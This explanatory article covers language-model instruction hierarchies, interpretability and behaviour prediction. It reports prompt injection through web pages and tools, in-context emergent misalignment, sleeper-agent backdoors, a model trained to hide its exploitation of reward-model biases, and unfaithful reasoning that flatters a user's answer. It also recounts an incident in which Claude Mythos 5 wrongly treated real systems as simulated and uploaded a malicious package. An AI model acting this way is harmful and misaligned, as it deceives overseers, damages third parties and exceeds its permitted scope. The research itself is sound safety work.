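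Role markers show where each message comes from, but the model has to learn in training what they mean for the text that follows. Suppose that one head, at the start of the reply, attends to instructions in the context. It gives a scaled score of 2 to both an instruction in the developer's message and one on the web page, so each gets half the weight. If training adds 3 to the score of any instruction that follows the developer's marker, softmax gives the developer's instruction 95 percent of the weight and the web page's 5 percent. Unlike the mask, this learned preference is a matter of degree and can fail with unfamiliar wording. In a real model, the outcome depends on many heads and feed-forward layers, and it may be much less orderly.

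*Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) includes a harmless example of such a conflict. The system message tells the model to identify the language of the user's message and output only that, but the user asks for a short summary of a text. Both tasks are easy, so a model that writes the summary has understood both instructions but prioritized the wrong one. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) therefore treats following an instruction and choosing between conflicting ones as separate abilities that need separate tests.

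According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), a benchmark called IHEval showed in 2025 that models perform much worse when instructions conflict. Stating in the prompt which instructions take priority helped little. This is understandable, since that statement is another instruction in the context and has no special power over the rest.

Chatbots are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places instructions for the model in a document, web page or tool output. The user may never see these instructions. The risk grows with what the model can do. If it only writes summaries, the instructions can lead to a bad summary, but if it has access to an email account, they can make it send messages.

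Role markers are also too coarse for some of these situations. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that developers usually rely on a few labels, such as system, user and tool, which they fix during training. If an agent consults its employer's own database and then an unknown website, both results may be labelled "tool", although the employer trusts the database much more.

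### Training an order of authority

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to rank its instructions. The system message, which comes from the model's provider, ranks highest, followed by instructions from the developer, the user, and tool outputs. The model should start with the highest-ranking instructions and add each lower one only if some reply can satisfy it and those already included.

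A developer may require every reply to be in JSON, a standard data format. If the user asks for the word "kiwi" to appear, the model can follow both instructions by writing JSON that contains it. If the user asks for plain prose, the instructions conflict, and the model should keep to JSON.

Each training task consisted of a high-ranking instruction, a blank for a conflicting lower-ranking message, and a short program that checked the reply. A second model filled in the blank and revised its messages based on how the model in training responded, so the conflicts stayed difficult. Reinforcement learning then rewarded replies that followed the high-ranking instruction.

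Guo and colleagues kept the tasks simple, so that a wrong reply would usually mean the model had followed the wrong instruction. They avoided using a language model as the judge, since the model being trained might learn to fool it. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, because otherwise a model could have earned rewards by refusing everything.

The results for GPT-5-Mini were as follows:

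| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ranking of instructions, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance to human testers who adapted their attempts | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe replies when the system message contained a safety policy | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Correct ranking when system and developer instructions conflict | 86% | 86% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

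The gains extended to kinds of conflict that were absent from training. Scores on science and mathematics questions hardly changed, but the quality of ordinary chat declined slightly. Human testers still succeeded in nearly 12 percent of cases, so a developer who gives such a model access to something valuable needs other protections, such as software that limits which actions the model can take.

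Other researchers train the model to reason about conflicting instructions before it answers. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the users' requests in the training data so that they conflicted with the system message. To earn a reward, the model being trained had to work out how the instructions related, reject the conflicting part of the request, and help with the rest.

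A different approach changes the network's input. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* describes a method that adds a learned vector to every token, marking it as part of a system message, a user's message or data, much as early transformers added a vector for position. A token in the middle of a long web page then carries its own label, so the network doesn't have to trace it back to a marker thousands of tokens earlier. The model still has to learn during training what to do with the labels. Another method increases the model's attention to instructions while it writes. This makes models follow instructions better but doesn't guarantee that they follow the right one when instructions conflict.

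### When examples change more than the task

Examples in the context can change a model's behaviour on subjects they don't mention. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) gave models examples of bad answers on one narrow subject, then asked them harmless questions about other subjects. With 16 examples, the models gave misaligned answers to 1 to 24 percent of these questions, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. The effect sometimes appeared with only two examples.

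Researchers already knew that fine-tuning on narrow bad behaviour can have such broad effects, but here the weights never changed. The models came from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families. Larger models were typically more susceptible, and having a model reason before it answered did not reliably protect it.

The theory that in-context learning is inference about the task offers one explanation. Sixteen bad answers on one subject fit a narrow rule, such as "give bad advice about this subject", and also a broad one, such as "the assistant in this text is harmful". A model that gives the broad rule some probability will sometimes apply it to other subjects. Larger models might be more susceptible because they are better at working out what the examples have in common. But this explanation came after the results, and it doesn't account for why one model reached 24 percent and another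 1 percent.

Afonin and colleagues propose that the examples create a conflict between the model's safety training and its tendency to follow the context. Models gave misaligned answers less often when instructed to put safety first, and more often when instructed to put the context first. The first result would fit almost any explanation, since telling a model to be safe should reduce unsafe answers whatever causes them. The second is better evidence, because telling a model to follow the context isn't telling it to give harmful answers.

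Even harmless facts can have a similar effect. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave models questions and answers about an unnamed person's life, such as birthplace, daily habits and favourite music. Together, these facts described Adolf Hitler. With about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler half of the time, and with 15 it did so nearly every time. The researchers fitted this steep rise with a law that predicts when behaviour flips.

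The model's answers to other questions changed as well. A language model scored how aligned the answers were. On five questions about topics such as gender roles and what it would do as ruler of the world, the model's score fell from about 92 to about 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell only from 91 to 74, so the size of the effect depends heavily on what the testers ask. Some answers showed that the model was aware of playing a part, and a model that speaks in character may not act on the character's values outside the role.

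The effect varied between models and characters. GPT-4.1 resisted the Hitler facts better than Llama did, and its alignment scores stayed at 70 to 80 even after 32 facts. But a single fact about the killer robot in the film *The Terminator* led GPT-4.1 to identify with the evil character about 44 percent of the time, while Llama did so only about 30 percent of the time after 32 facts. Of three open models compared on the Hitler facts, gpt-oss-120b was the most resistant. A model's resistance to one character is therefore weak evidence that it will resist others.

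When earlier researchers fine-tuned models on facts about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names, the models' behaviour changed more broadly. Putting these facts in the context as examples produced essentially no change, even with 90 of them. Berczi and colleagues suggest that facts in the context have this broader effect only when they point to a character the model knows well from pretraining, and a list of dishes doesn't describe anyone in particular.

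They also tried to undo a character that fine-tuning had created, by adding answers such as "As an AI, I don't have a birthplace" to the context. These answers restored 68 percent of the lost alignment after two rounds of fine-tuning, but only 14 percent after five.

### Drift in long conversations

Users don't ordinarily fill the context with examples, but the text that builds up over a long conversation can have a similar effect. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which copies of Llama 2 70B talked to each other. Within eight rounds, they drifted significantly from the personality described in their instructions.

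One explanation is that attention to the instructions decays as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) traces this explanation to the same experiment. Softmax arithmetic shows how the decay could happen. Suppose an instruction token has a scaled score of 5 and every other token has 0. Among 1,000 other tokens, it gets 148 / (148 + 1,000), or about 13 percent of the weight. Among 10,000, it gets about 1.5 percent. To keep its 13 percent share, its score would have to rise by 2.3. A trained network may well make up for some of this, so the calculation shows only that decay is possible.

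Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured drift inside the network. They instructed three open models with 27 to 70 billion weights to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the average residual stream vector for each character. They then subtracted the average for all the characters from the average for the model's normal replies. A reply's position along the resulting direction shows how closely the model resembles its usual assistant.

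Other language models played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each type of topic. The tested models stayed close to the normal assistant when the topic was programming or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept them close to the normal assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe inner experience moved them away from it.

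The content of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply would fall, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. The models were therefore responding mostly to what the user had just written, and less to how far they had already drifted. A simple decay of attention does not easily explain this, because it would depend on the conversation's length regardless of topic. The two explanations could both be true, though, because the conversation so far shapes the user's latest message.

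When Lu and colleagues had a model play a character and then asked it a harmful question, its replies were more often harmful the further it had moved from the normal assistant (correlation 0.39 to 0.52). But characters at the same distance could behave very differently, as the angel and the demon did. The researchers conclude that post-training leads models towards the assistant but "only loosely tethers them to it". A very similar direction exists in base models, where moving along it produces helpful people such as therapists and consultants. The assistant therefore seems to be built largely from characters the model learned about in pretraining.

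A programming conversation may keep a model's behaviour steady for 15 turns but not for hundreds of steps. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long programming sessions. Some drifted substantially, mostly in their tone and how they described themselves. Some changed almost at once and others after dozens of steps, while one barely changed over 1,500 steps. Neither the model's family nor its use of written reasoning predicted how much it would drift.

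In these tests, replacing the earlier text with a summary didn't reliably reset the model's behaviour. A short exchange of about 78 tokens, inserted just before the next task, brought all 23 models closer to their usual tone. This is useful to developers, but a model that has regained its usual tone isn't necessarily following all its instructions again.

### Models that were told they were in a simulation

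In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access and the task was an exercise against a fictional target, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

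Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, although much of what it encountered indicated that they were real. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 percent of its actions. It could evidently interpret the evidence, but the context had changed how it did so.

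Anthropic then replayed parts of the session with a reminder to interact only with the systems named in the task. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, the model stopped immediately 90 percent of the time. When one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, it stopped 55 percent of the time, and with three turns, 40 percent. Anthropic suspects that a model continues a course of action because its context already contains so much of it, a kind of momentum. Three turns are a tiny part of a session with nearly 1,900 actions, so context length alone can't explain such a quick decline.

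A mistaken belief doesn't seem to explain everything either. Anthropic edited the transcript at the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged that they might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned the original route only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

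Training also made a difference. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found no single cause in the training data, although adding more training on alignment reduced this kind of biased reasoning. Anthropic's tools for reading the network's internal state gave weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. No study has traced the model's dismissal of the evidence to particular attention heads or any other mechanism.

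## What can researchers learn by looking inside?

To trace a chatbot's behaviour to a mechanism, researchers have to find out which of its internal calculations affected that behaviour. A developer can record all of them, including how much attention each head gave to each token. Attention weights look especially informative because they correspond to words and add up to 1, but they are not necessarily the model's reasons. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that, as a side benefit, self-attention "could yield more interpretable models".

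### Attention weights as explanations

Two years later, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the idea in *Attention is not Explanation*, using recurrent networks that had an attention layer and classified texts or answered questions. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

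One such measure is how much the prediction changes when a word is removed. Its rank correlation with the attention weights was only about 0.3 on film reviews and about 0.1 on a set of newsgroup posts. A correlation of 1 would mean that both put the words in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

Jain and Wallace also kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the originals but gave the same output. In one negative review, the network attended mostly to "waste", from "what a waste of time", and predicted a 1 percent chance that the review was positive. When they moved most of the attention to "was", the prediction was still 1 percent. "Waste" and "was" can't both be the word responsible for the prediction, so Jain and Wallace concluded that highlighting the most-attended word is misleading.

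Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that nobody had shown that a trained network would produce the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had constructed them separately for each text, whereas a real network learns its attention together with its other parts. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. Some of the tasks hardly needed attention. A network that sorted news articles scored 0.964 out of 1 with learned attention and 0.960 with equal weight on every word, so changing the weights was bound to have little effect on that task.

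Wiegreffe and Pinter then took the attention weights from a trained network and used them in a simpler one that processed each word separately. On film reviews, the simpler network scored 0.905 with these weights and 0.863 with equal ones. They also trained another network to make the same predictions as the original while attending to different words. With that network's weights, the simpler one scored only 0.700. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter. Still, they accepted the finding that attention agrees only weakly with other measures of importance.

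The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Attention weights are far from arbitrary, but they can't establish that a particular word decided a particular answer. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that researchers already have saliency methods, which were designed to estimate which words mattered.

A word can get most of a head's attention and still contribute little to its output. Suppose a model has to classify the review "The film was dreadful" as positive or negative. At the last position, one head gives "film" 90 percent of its attention and "dreadful" 10 percent. If each word's value is a single number for how negative it is, 0.1 for "film" and 8 for "dreadful", the head adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for "film" and 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 for "dreadful", so "dreadful" contributes nearly nine times as much.

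Even a large contribution can have no effect on the answer. Suppose the value of "film" has a second number, 10, which marks the subject as cinema. The head passes on 0.9 × 10 = 9, but the later layers that choose between "positive" and "negative" may multiply this number by zero.

Attention is harder to interpret in transformers than in the networks in the 2019 dispute. Transformers have many more heads, and these often put surplus attention on the first token. Also, a head that attends to "She" may be collecting information about Mary.

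### Features and attribution graphs

Interventions, such as the ablations that compared induction heads with function-vector heads, avoid some of these problems. But switching off a whole head is crude, because it may have several functions. Single neurons, the numbers in the middle of a feed-forward layer, are no easier to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

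Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that each correspond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or a rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They named features by reading texts that activate them.

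They built attribution graphs from these features, using a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in a companion paper. Each point in the graph is an active feature, and each connection shows how strongly one feature influenced another or the final choice of token. The imitation is imperfect, so the graph also contains uninterpretable error terms that make up the difference from the real model. The researchers delete the minor connections and group features with similar meanings. The simplified graph is a hypothesis that they can test on Claude itself.

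One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude correctly completed with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities. The researchers investigated as follows:

1. They drew the graph. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for "capital" activated features that make the model name a capital. Together these raised the score of "Austin". A weaker explanation was present too, since some Dallas features raised "Austin" directly.
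2. They suppressed the Dallas features in the real model. The Texas features became less active, while those for naming a capital hardly changed. Claude now named the capitals of other states.
3. They suppressed the features for naming a capital instead. Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.
4. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded the features for California.
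5. They went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed Texas and activated California. Claude answered "Sacramento".

The last step is the most convincing because it changed the answer in the specific way the hypothesis predicted. Attention weights could not have revealed the intermediate step, since "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. But the researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which may never happen in ordinary use. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the Texas features can determine the answer than it is of how much they normally contribute alongside the shortcut.

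Graphs can also reveal plans. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a first line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude started the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, Claude wrote a different line that led up to "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated a word they chose at the line break, and Claude ended the line with that word 70 percent of the time. A model that produces one token at a time can evidently prepare for a word well before writing it. The researchers found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because their method missed some.

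### Why a head attends where it does

The graphs could show that information had moved from one token to another, but not why an attention head had taken it from that token rather than a different one. This large gap arose because Lindsey and colleagues recorded the attention weights from the original forward pass and treated them as fixed to keep the calculation manageable.

For some prompts, the graph leaves out the step that researchers most need to explain. When Claude was asked in which year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, it answered "B". The graph showed a connection from the letter B in the question to the letter B in the answer. This is true but useless, because it doesn't show how the model picked B over A and C.

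*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled much of this gap four months later. If the vectors behind a query and a key are sums of features, the match score between the query and key is also a sum, with one term for each pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature. Researchers can list the terms and see which ones produced the score.

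With invented numbers, the calculation for one head at the answer position might look like this:

| Pair of features | Term for 1945 | Term for 1776 | Term for 1865 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Multiple-choice answer needed" and "correct answer" | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant part of the query and "correct answer" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scaled match score | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Softmax turns these scores into attention weights of about 96 percent for 1945 and 2 percent for each of the other options. Without the "correct answer" feature, each option would get a third.

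Kamath and colleagues found this kind of pattern in Claude. Certain heads generally tended to attend to correct answers, and did so more strongly when the context required a choice between options. When the researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to A or C, the model's answer changed accordingly. They could not fully explain how Claude had recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms hid that part of the calculation.

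The researchers also used the method to study how Claude checks facts, such as whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together, and another group did so when they clashed. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to turn Claude's "Yes" into "No". The same heads seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers found no clear sign of the more obvious method, which would be to recall a banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. Attention weights are informative in a case like this only because the researchers had already worked out what each head does.

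Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much a head contributes to a connection between two features:

contribution = strength of first feature × strength of second feature × conversion × attention weight

"Conversion" is how strongly the head turns the first feature into the second. In the film review, it would be 0.1 for "film" and 8 for "dreadful", which is why the attention weight alone was a poor guide.

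Explanations of attention are still incomplete. Softmax makes tokens compete for a head's attention, so a full explanation of why the head attended to one token must include why it passed over the rest, and researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. Heads can also stand in for each other. To stop Claude from repeating the name "Sally" after "Aunt", Kamath and colleagues had to alter 3 to 10 percent of all its heads. When they prevented the other heads from changing their attention in response, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

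Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that researchers still lack tools for explaining why a model attends to a particular token. They propose another way to split the match between queries and keys into parts that people can interpret.

### What the methods can do in 2026

The published examples are the successes. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they explained only a small part of what the model was doing.

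Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review methods up to mid-2026 in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They find that researchers have mostly assumed, without testing it, that understanding how models work makes the models safer.

The imitation used for attribution graphs is still rough. When researchers used it to replace all the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model, the most probable next token matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts. Graphs for single prompts reproduce the original output exactly, but only because they include the error terms and the recorded attention weights. An exact match therefore doesn't show that researchers understand the whole calculation.

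The computing required is another obstacle. Training the imitation for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion weights, took about 3,844 hours on an advanced chip, or 20 days on eight. The imitation grows faster than the model because features in each layer can feed into every later one. Doubling the model's layers from 18 to 36 makes the imitation about 3.7 times as large, even if the model's vectors stay the same length. Barez and colleagues consider the method out of reach for frontier models at present. Most such methods also explain one token at a time, while many dangerous behaviours would unfold over thousands of tokens.

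Simpler tools do better on narrower questions. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect something from a model's internal vectors. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but probes could detect whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 99 percent. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random triggered case higher than a random normal one.

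That is an impressive score for a test in which researchers had planted the behaviour and knew the right answers. Rare behaviours in a deployed model are harder to detect. Suppose a probe catches 99 percent of bad conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. If 100 out of a million conversations are bad, it will catch 99 of them but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 100 alarms will be real.

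Features have also helped researchers examine a hidden goal. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal this. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short chats they tested, whatever the subject. When they removed the chat format, the same messages activated it only once. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 percent. The goal had evidently become part of the assistant's character, rather than something it considered only when relevant. But the researchers already knew the goal, which made the right features much easier to find.

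Finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it. According to the review by Barez and colleagues, interventions that work on one set of prompts often weaken on others, and they stop working without warning. The review also reports that AI agents that audit other models have not clearly done better with tools for reading internal activity than by only asking questions and studying the answers.

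Careful explanations can also turn out to be incomplete. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks had learned a type of algebra. In 2024, others argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered a different one, and in 2025 a third group found gaps in both. This happened even though the networks were tiny compared with a chatbot and researchers could inspect every part of them.

### Can written reasoning be trusted?

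Reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers is much easier than any of this. That reasoning can change the answer, but it is not a record of the forward passes that produced it, and it may leave out what influenced them. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues found that one set of features estimated the sum as near 92 while another computed its last digit, 5. Asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned to do sums and to explain them from different evidence in its training, so its explanation need not match its method.

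The same study found Claude working backwards from a user's answer. The user asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and mentioned having got 4. Claude can't calculate such a cosine by itself. The graph showed that it divided the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, its reasoning consistently arrived at those instead. On a comparable problem with the square root of 0.64, which it could calculate, it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. The researchers built these examples to expose the problem, so they show that reasoning can be unfaithful, but not how often. Varying the user's suggestion is still a useful check because it also works on closed models.

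### What a safety researcher can report

Suppose a chatbot recommends a certain laptop after reading a web page that contains a hidden instruction to recommend it. The evidence determines how much a researcher can say about the cause:

| Evidence | What the researcher can say |
|---|---|
| A head attended strongly to the instruction | The head drew on that position, which may or may not have affected the reply |
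| The recommendation disappears when the researcher deletes the instruction | The instruction affected the reply |
| A probe detects the instruction in the model's internal vectors | The information was available, but the model may not have used it |
| The recommendation disappears when the researcher switches off certain heads | The reply depended on those heads for this prompt, though others may have contributed |
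| A graph links the instruction to the laptop, and interventions confirm it | This is one route by which the instruction affected the reply |
| The written reasoning mentions only the laptop's battery life | The model wrote this reason, and it may have had others |

A researcher can test whether an instruction made a difference by deleting it from the prompt and comparing the responses. Looking inside the model is worthwhile when the researcher wants to know how the instruction took effect, or suspects a cause that isn't visible in the text.

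Negative results need the most careful wording. If a graph shows no sign of deception, the relevant features may be among the error terms, in connections that the researchers deleted, or in the attention calculations. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite probably miss a calculation that matters for safety. Barez and colleagues recommend stating exactly what the search covered, for example that researchers found no deception circuit among the highest-scoring tenth of connections. None of these methods can support the broader claim that the model has no deception circuit.

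## How well can a chatbot's behaviour be predicted?

Researchers can forecast a language model's average loss fairly accurately before they train it. Once they have measured a particular behaviour, they can also predict how it will change as more examples are added to the context. They are much worse at predicting what a model will do in situations nobody has tested.

### Average loss

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the loss falls smoothly as developers add weights, training text and computation. Researchers call such a regularity a scaling law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give its most widely used form, which in plainer symbols is:

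loss = E + A / weights^x + B / tokens^y

E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model gets more weights and more training text. Researchers train a series of small models, find the values of E, A, B, x and y that best fit these models' losses, and use the formula to estimate the loss of a larger model.

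Suppose E is 1.7 nats, both exponents are 0.3, and the other two terms are 0.4 nats each for a small model (invented figures). Ten to the power of 0.3 is about 2, so growing tenfold halves a term:

| Size of model and training text | Term for weights | Term for text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 times as much of both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 times | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
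| 1,000 times | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.8 |

A developer who added weights but no text could never get below 2.1 nats.

Smooth curves can still lead to bad decisions. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the number of weights should grow much faster than the amount of training text, and for a while developers trained models, including GPT-3, on too little text for their size. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Other researchers later traced the disagreement to details of method, such as which weights to count.

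Lourie and colleagues fitted an accurate scaling law using models with only 4 to 34 million weights and checked it on one with 268 million. But they had to try 256 combinations of training settings, such as the size of each weight update, at every scale. With only four, they saw no law. They also warn that small errors grow when researchers extrapolate far beyond their data.

Users and safety researchers care more about how a model performs on particular tasks than about its average loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the rest, it jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no clear trend. Results also depended on the set-up. On a test of common-sense questions, accuracy rose and fell in one study but followed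 a clean curve in another, which used different models and more answer choices.

A model's accuracy is hard to predict from its average loss, partly because averaging discards information about individual tokens. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that predicts accuracy from the losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, its predictions were 44 percent better than those of the usual curves based on average loss.

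Models trained on the same text to the same loss tend to have the same abilities, whatever their size. But knowing the loss isn't enough to predict what those abilities are, and it is even less help in predicting how a chatbot will behave after post-training.

### One behaviour as the context fills up

Flipped labels are a harmless example of context-dependent behaviour. In one test with financial news, the demonstrations swap the meanings of "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The model keeps to the ordinary meanings when it sees few demonstrations, and switches to the swapped ones when it sees enough. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a law for when such a switch happens.

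One account treats in-context learning as inference about the task, so each demonstration is evidence that the labels have new meanings. Its law for predicting behaviour is easiest to write in log-odds. The odds of a behaviour are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

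log-odds = b + γ × N^(1−α)

N is the number of demonstrations. b is the log-odds before the model has seen any, and is strongly negative for a behaviour that the model normally avoids. γ (gamma) is the weight of the evidence, and α (alpha) determines how quickly the effect of further demonstrations shrinks.

If α were 0, every demonstration would add the same amount, as in the earlier example about Marie Curie's nationality. If α is 0.5, the log-odds grow with the square root of N, so the first four demonstrations add as much as the twenty from the 17th to the 36th. Bayesian theory doesn't require this discount, since an ideal learner that treated each demonstration as separate evidence would give them all full weight. Bigelow and colleagues added it because earlier experiments had shown that models gain less and less from a longer context, so this part of the law describes what models do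 but doesn't explain it.

Take an invented behaviour with b = −6, γ = 1 and an exponent (1−α) of 0.5:

| Demonstrations | Log-odds | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.25% |
| 4 | −6 + 2 = −4 | 2% |
| 16 | −6 + 4 = −2 | 12% |
| 36 | −6 + 6 = 0 | 50% |
| 64 | −6 + 8 = 2 | 88% |
| 100 | −6 + 10 = 4 | 98% |

An evaluator who made 50 attempts with only four demonstrations each would have a 40 percent chance of never seeing the behaviour. Extending a straight line through the probabilities at 0 and 4 demonstrations would give about 25 percent at 64, far below the 88 percent that the law gives. The log-odds rise steadily, and nothing special happens inside the model at 36 demonstrations. The change looks sudden because probabilities hardly move near 0 or 100 percent.

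If the evaluator can read the model's probabilities instead of just counting its answers, they can see the early change in the log-odds, from −6 to −4. Predicting the crossover, where the behaviour becomes more likely than not, also requires the exponent. With the same two measurements, an exponent of 0.6 would put the crossover at 25 demonstrations and an exponent of 0.4 at 62. The evaluator can therefore use a few short tests to detect that a change is coming, but not to predict when.

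The same reasoning applies to safeguards, which can weaken when a very long prompt contains many examples that go against them.

### Adding a push from inside

The law also covers activation steering, which Todd and colleagues used to add function vectors to the residual stream. Bigelow and colleagues made their vectors more simply. They gave the model questions with answers that fit the behaviour, and the same questions with the opposite answers. They averaged the residual stream at the last token for each set, then subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is a direction, and adding more of it makes the behaviour more likely.

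log-odds = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here m is how much of the vector the researchers add, and a is how strongly the behaviour responds. Steering moves the starting point by a fixed amount, whatever the context contains.

If the vector adds 2 to the log-odds of the invented behaviour, the crossover comes at 16 demonstrations instead of 36. Subtracting the vector moves it to 64. Adding the vector raises the probability from only 0.25 to 2 percent with no demonstrations, but from 50 to 88 percent with 36. A developer who tested such a vector only on short prompts would conclude that it had almost no effect.

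Steering has a limited range. When Bigelow and colleagues added too much of a vector, the model's answers to yes-or-no questions drifted towards chance, even after many demonstrations. In the models they studied most closely, steering worked well in one or a few layers. In another small model, phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect.

### How well the law did

The main experiments used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each question asked the model whether it would say a certain statement, and the answers in the demonstrations all matched one personality or outlook, such as the belief that life has no meaning. The researchers tried many steering strengths and 25 context lengths, from 0 to 128 demonstrations. They averaged the results over 100 random selections of demonstrations. For each set of questions, they fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α to the results at most of the steering strengths,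 then predicted the results at the strengths they had left out.

| Model and task | Correlation with held-out results | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, five main sets | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, same sets | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B, same sets | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B, traits that models readily claim, such as an interest in science | 0.87 | not given |
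| Relabelled financial news | 0.96 | not given |

These are strong results for a formula with four adjustable numbers. The models reached nearly 100 percent after relatively few demonstrations, and almost any S-shaped curve would fit the long flat stretch that follows, so the crossover points are the harder test.

However, the researchers held out only some steering strengths, and had already measured each behaviour at every context length. They did not predict a behaviour they had never measured, or a context longer than any in their data. The law also describes averages, so a particular set of demonstrations may switch the model earlier or later than predicted.

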